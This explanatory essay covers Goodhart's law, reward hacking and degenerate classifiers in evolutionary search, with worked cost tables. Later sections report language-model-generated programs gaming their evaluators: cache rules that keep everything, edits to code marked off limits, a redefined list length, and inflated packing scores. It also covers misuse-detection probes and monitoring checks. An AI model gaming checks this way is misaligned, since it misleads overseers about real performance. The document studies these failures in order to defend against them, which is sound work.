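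Users who can't estimate the costs may still know how many false alarms they can accept. The Neyman-Pearson approach maximises TPR subject to a limit on FPR. A limit of 0.05 rules out C and leaves the new-device rule as the best single candidate, with a TPR of only 0.20. Using C for a random 41% of cases and the new-device rule for the rest raises the expected TPR to 0.44 and just meets the limit. But the label of some cases then depends on chance, which would be hard to justify to a patient or a loan applicant.

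The user can also set a minimum TPR and choose the candidate with the lowest FPR that meets it. If the minimum is 0.90, only all-positive qualifies in the table. The user can therefore still end up choosing a degenerate classifier from the front if the search has found nothing better in the required range.

A designer who knows the limit in advance can build it into the search. Deb and colleagues describe a tournament rule in which a candidate within the limit beats one outside it. If both are within it, the one with the better objective wins, and if both are outside, the one with the smaller violation wins. With TPR as the objective and an FPR limit of 0.10, the all-positive classifier loses to every candidate with a lower FPR, and the all-negative one loses to any candidate within the limit that correctly identifies a positive. However, the all-negative classifier beats one with a TPR of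 0.95 and an FPR of 0.11, so it could spread early in a run if few candidates meet the limit.

Measured rates are also an imprecise basis for choosing a classifier. With 50 positives, TPR can take only 51 values, so a front has at most 51 different pairs of rates. Neighbouring classifiers may differ by a single positive, or 0.02 in TPR, while C's TPR has a standard error of about 0.06. A classifier whose FPR exactly meets the limit on the search data has roughly an even chance of exceeding it on new cases, and a higher chance if the search has overfitted. The user should therefore choose on fresh cases, as with a threshold, and leave some margin below the FPR limit.

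The choice becomes much harder with more classes. Everson and Fieldsend point out that *Q* classes have *Q*(*Q* − 1) error rates, because a case from each class can be misclassified as any of the others. That makes two rates for two classes, six for three and 90 for ten. In one experiment, they evolved a nearest-neighbour classifier on 300 cases from three classes. They tried 10,000 settings, each with 100 sets of error costs, and ended with a front of about 7,500 options.

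## The gap between the score and the intended goal

A search that maximises TPR and returns an all-positive classifier is one case of a general problem with proxies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces this problem to a remark that Charles Goodhart made in 1975: a pattern found in data tends to break down when people start using it to control outcomes. This became known as Goodhart's law, and its popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

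The six classifiers from the comparison of separate objectives show such a collapse. If a miss costs as much as ten false alarms, their costs are:

| Classifier | TPR | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-negative | 0.00 | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| New-device rule | 0.20 | 40 | 15 | 415 |
| F | 0.70 | 15 | 190 | 340 |
| C | 0.80 | 10 | 95 | **195** |
| E | 0.84 | 8 | 333 | 413 |
| All-positive | 1.00 | 0 | 950 | 950 |

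From all-negative to C, cost falls as TPR rises. Beyond C, cost rises with TPR, and the classifier with the highest TPR has the highest cost. A designer who had seen only the four classifiers up to C might well conclude that TPR is a good guide.

### Which variants of Goodhart's law apply

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can separate a proxy from its goal:

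- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

They add that these often occur together.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law fits the table. The relationship between TPR and expected cost breaks down at high TPR because TPR leaves out the false-alarm term, which can be safely ignored only when false alarms are few.

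The extremal variant does not fit perfectly, because it assumes that the proxy was once a good guide, which may never have been true in a first population of random candidates. A rule that flags a random share *t* of the 1,000 cases has an expected cost of 500(1 − *t*) + 950*t*, or 500 + 450*t*. Among such rules, a higher TPR means a higher cost from the start, so the missing term is the more basic explanation.

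Noise is a separate problem, the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it affects every fitness function, including expected cost. Suppose 500 candidates all have a true TPR of 0.80 and make independent errors on 50 positive cases. The best of them will typically catch 47 or 48, for a measured TPR of 0.94 or 0.96. Selection picks that candidate, but it will catch only about 80% of new positive cases.

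*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for the noise. In a search, that means pulling every score towards the population mean. If the candidates' true TPRs vary about as much as the measurement error does, then on average half of a candidate's lead over that mean is luck. But halving every lead leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate wins the tournament. The correction gives the designer a better estimate of how good the winner is, but choosing a better winner requires more cases or fresh ones.

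More cases don't help with the missing term, because all-positive scores 1 however many there are.

The causal variant of Goodhart's law does not apply to true positive rate (TPR). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this variant with a model that learns to prefer long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. But raising TPR lowers the expected cost as long as false alarms stay the same. The adversarial variant does not apply either, because it requires an agent with its own goals, and mutation and tournaments have none.

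El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The lucky candidate illustrates the weak form, because its extra measured TPR gains nothing. Moving from C to all-positive illustrates the strong form, because the cost rises from 195 to 950. They prove that the form depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. The theorem does not apply directly here, because it concerns the limit as optimisation continues and TPR cannot exceed 1.

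### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise definition of a proxy that can mislead a search. They wrote it for reinforcement learning, where a program learns a way of behaving (a policy) from numerical rewards. Let *J*₁ be a policy's expected score on the proxy and *J*₂ its expected score on the true goal. The two are hackable if the available policies include a pair π and π′ with

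*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In other words, the proxy and the goal rank two policies in opposite orders. For classifiers, let *J*₁ be TPR and *J*₂ be the negative of the expected cost, so that higher is better. At a cost ratio of 10, C has a lower TPR than all-positive (0.80 against 1) but a higher *J*₂ (−195 against −950).

A proxy can omit part of the goal without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because a policy that gains a point on it can lose at most one point in the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Omissions are harmless if everything left out matters no more, combined, than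 any single thing the proxy counts.

The same condition gives an exact limit for TPR. Catching one more positive saves the cost of *r* false alarms and can add at most 950 false alarms. If *r* is at least 950, a labelling of the 1,000 cases with a higher TPR can never have a higher cost than one with a lower TPR, so the two measures are unhackable. At any lower ratio they are hackable, because a classifier that catches 49 of the 50 positives with no false alarms has a cost of *r*, while labelling every case positive has a higher TPR but a cost of 950.

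That safety disappears if classifiers may label cases at random. Suppose *r* is 2,000, and one classifier catches 49 positives with no false alarms, for a cost of 2,000. Another catches the same 49, flags the last positive with a probability of 10%, and flags every negative. The second has a higher expected TPR (0.982 against 0.98) but also a higher expected cost (2,750 against 2,000). Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for reinforcement learning. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy and a goal are unhackable only if they rank policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

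The definition is very strict and does not distinguish bad proxies from fairly good ones. Balanced accuracy is also hackable at a cost ratio of 10, because it ranks the earlier classifier with 45 true positives and 150 false alarms above C. But selecting that classifier instead of C raises the cost only from 195 to 200, whereas selecting the all-positive classifier, which TPR ranks above C, raises it to 950.

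*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive and argues for a threshold on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting version, in which a proxy that correlates with the goal under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference does. Suppose the reference is classifier F, which the user now relies on and which has a cost of 340. If the choice is between C, the all-positive classifier and the classifier with 150 false alarms, maximising TPR gives a cost of 950 and maximising balanced accuracy gives a cost of 200. Only TPR is hackable by this definition, which is closer to what a designer needs to know.

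### Language models as authors of candidates

Whether a proxy can be hacked depends on which candidates the search can produce. A tree of arithmetic operations can only return a number for each case. Programs written by a language model can do anything the programming language allows, and some raise their score by exploiting the code that computes it.

Such exploits are older than language models. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, evolved in 2002, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation as intended.

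A recent search for memory-saving rules produced almost exactly the all-positive classifier. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of one) in a cache. Long prompts make this cache very large, so an eviction rule discards the entries the model is least likely to need. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to rewrite eviction rules and scored each rule by how well the first model performed with it on a benchmark of long texts.

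Two of four runs returned rules that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache but kept all of it. The rules scored 95.6, and the model scored 95.7 with the whole cache. Poudel and colleagues found this suspiciously close, so they checked which entries the rules kept. Each rule was meant to rearrange the entries so that the *k* most important came last, then return only those *k*. A mutation had deleted the few characters that cut the list, so the function returned every entry, and the evaluator did not check the length.

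A rule that keeps everything is an all-positive classifier if "keep" is the positive label. The benchmark score drops when a rule discards something the model needs (a miss), but not when it keeps something useless (a false alarm). The memory limit should have restricted how much the rule could keep, but the evaluator didn't enforce it.

Once Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing rule in the comparison scored 70.6, and the rule the project eventually produced scored 84.6. The exploit had thus created a plateau where a mediocre rule and a very poor one had the same score.

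The exploit appeared again in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. By iteration 1,073 the run had produced a rule that scored about 90.7 without the exploit, within half a point of the project's best. At iteration 1,264 a rule that kept everything replaced it. This time the mutation had changed code that comments marked as off limits, but the program that applied the changes did not enforce those comments.

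Poudel and colleagues now require that any rule for selecting individual entries return exactly the permitted number, without duplicates. The evaluator marks any other output as invalid and gives it no quality score. This has the same effect as requiring a classifier to flag exactly 100 of 1,000 cases.

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) evolved code to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their evaluator always used its own choice of data and its own loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors, so candidate programs could not change these parts of the evaluation. This also ruled out genuine improvements to the loss function, a sacrifice the researchers consider necessary.

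An ordinary random mutation could have deleted a few characters, but other exploits are harder to attribute to chance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. Candidate programs could not edit the evaluation function, but one defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. The paper describes such exploits as a frequent failure.

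Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, counted exploits on a geometry problem. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best valid results are about 2.636, but without a check for exploits, the highest recorded score was above ten billion.

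A reviewing agent flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's candidates in one set-up and 16.6% in another, but none of the weaker model's. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. Two models, one task and two runs per set-up are weak evidence for a general trend, but the runs without a reviewer are consistent with one, because the weaker model's best scores there stayed just below 2.636.

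### Google DeepMind's misuse detectors

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. The search started from one existing design, then generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

The fitness, which the search minimised, was the largest of several weighted error rates. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary short requests, 40 for false alarms on long ones, 6.7 for false alarms on cybersecurity requests, and 4 for missed attacks, whether short or long. (The main text leaves false alarms on long inputs out of the fitness, while an appendix includes them.)

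With these weights, a detector that flags everything scores 200 and one that flags nothing scores 4. To score below 4, a detector must keep false alarms on ordinary short requests below 2% and catch some attacks of each length. Taking the maximum is a strong safeguard because a detector can't offset one very high error rate with low ones elsewhere, as it could in a weighted sum.

The search roughly halved the starting design's test error. In the final comparison, which used different weights and retrained detectors, the error fell by only 28%, from 3.53% to 2.53%.

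Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came from noise, which is an example of the regressional variant. A detector's quality depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and the search had picked designs that were lucky. The researchers reduced this effect by training each design several times before scoring it. They also closed a scoring loophole in a related search, which had counted failed evaluations as successes.

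The results include detectors that look acceptable overall but are very lopsided on long inputs. None of the lopsided detectors in the table came from the evolutionary search. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two error rates.

| Detector | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | Balanced accuracy, long inputs | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 0.50 | 6.2% |
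| Attention probe (the starting design) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 0.56 | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.59 | 38.1% |
| Final evolved probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | **0.97** | **2.5%** |

On long inputs, the linear probe classifies almost every prompt as harmless. It averages its signal over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt hardly changes the result. The harmless long prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, but Kramár and colleagues trained all four detectors only on short inputs.

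The overall error reveals the problem with the MultiMax probe but not with the first two, because it weights a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a miss. That weighting is defensible, since real attacks are rare and false alarms affect many innocent users. But it lets a detector miss nearly every attack of one kind and still get a respectable score.

An earlier version of the measure counted false alarms 50 times as heavily. With those weights, the linear probe missed every long attack but had an overall error of 1.6%. The attention probe missed 92% of them and still tied for the third-lowest overall error of 15 methods. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights after noticing the extremely high miss rates.

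The evolved probe probably avoided this failure because its fitness had a separate term for missed attacks on long inputs. A probe that missed 87.9% of the attacks on long inputs, as the attention probe did, would have had a fitness of at least 3.5, hardly better than the 4 given to a probe that flags nothing.

### Monitoring during a search

The easiest check is to score three classifiers before the search starts: one that labels everything positive, one that labels everything negative and one that guesses at random. If fitness is the true positive rate, the all-positive classifier already gets the maximum score, so there is no point in running the search. If fitness is accuracy and 5% of the examples are positive, the all-negative classifier scores 0.95, and an evolved classifier has to beat that.

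Running these classifiers through the actual program is better than calculating their scores from the formula, because the program may contain mistakes. Before the first run, testing a rule that keeps every cache entry would have shown Poudel and colleagues that nothing enforced the limit. Knowing the score with the full cache still helped them, because it made 95.6 look suspicious.

During the run, the program should report the best candidate's TPR and TNR at the threshold that users will apply. Neither AUC nor a weighted total can replace these figures. The share of cases labelled positive is also worth recording, because a value near 0% or 100% is an obvious warning. If there are several kinds of input, each needs its own TPR and TNR. For example, the linear probe's misses on long inputs would be much harder to notice in an average over all attacks.

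Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking additional metrics that the search does not optimise. They started with a small run and investigated why these metrics lagged behind the fitness before starting a larger run. If the fitness keeps rising but the other metrics don't improve, the search may be fitting noise or exploiting a gap in the score. For a search on TPR, a good metric to track would be expected cost, calculated with a rough guess of the cost ratio.

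This protection weakens with use. A designer who restarts the search ten times and keeps the run with the best tracked metric has selected on that metric too, so its value is partly due to luck. The final estimate should come from fresh cases, as it should after choosing a threshold.

The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study looked at what the winning programs produced, often as pictures, and compared several metrics. They seldom read the programs themselves, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. A designer of classifiers can likewise inspect the confusion matrix and the predictions for a few dozen labelled cases, and an all-positive classifier is obvious in either.

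A second reviewer can read the code. In AlphaEvolve, a critique agent checks the experiment for known loopholes before the run. Bäuerle and colleagues found that it worked well against common loopholes, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. Ishibashi and colleagues use an agent that reviews each candidate after scoring and bars any it flags from becoming parents. They warn that a single candidate with an inflated score could otherwise dominate selection and spread degenerate strategies through the population.

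The results don't show that reviewing leads to better solutions. With the stronger model and a fixed budget, reviewing cut the number of candidates from 452 to 338 in one set-up and from 742 to 568 in the other. The best valid score was unchanged in the first set-up and slightly lower in the second. The reviewer caught no exploits from the weaker model, and reviewing lowered that model's best score in both set-ups.

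For the runs without a reviewer, however, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best, which was possible because no valid packing scores that high. No such cut-off exists for the true positive rate (TPR), since a perfect classifier and an all-positive one both score 1. A reviewer who looks only for tampering might also accept the all-positive classifier, because it breaks no rule of a search that maximises TPR. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the classifier is for and how serious each kind of error is.
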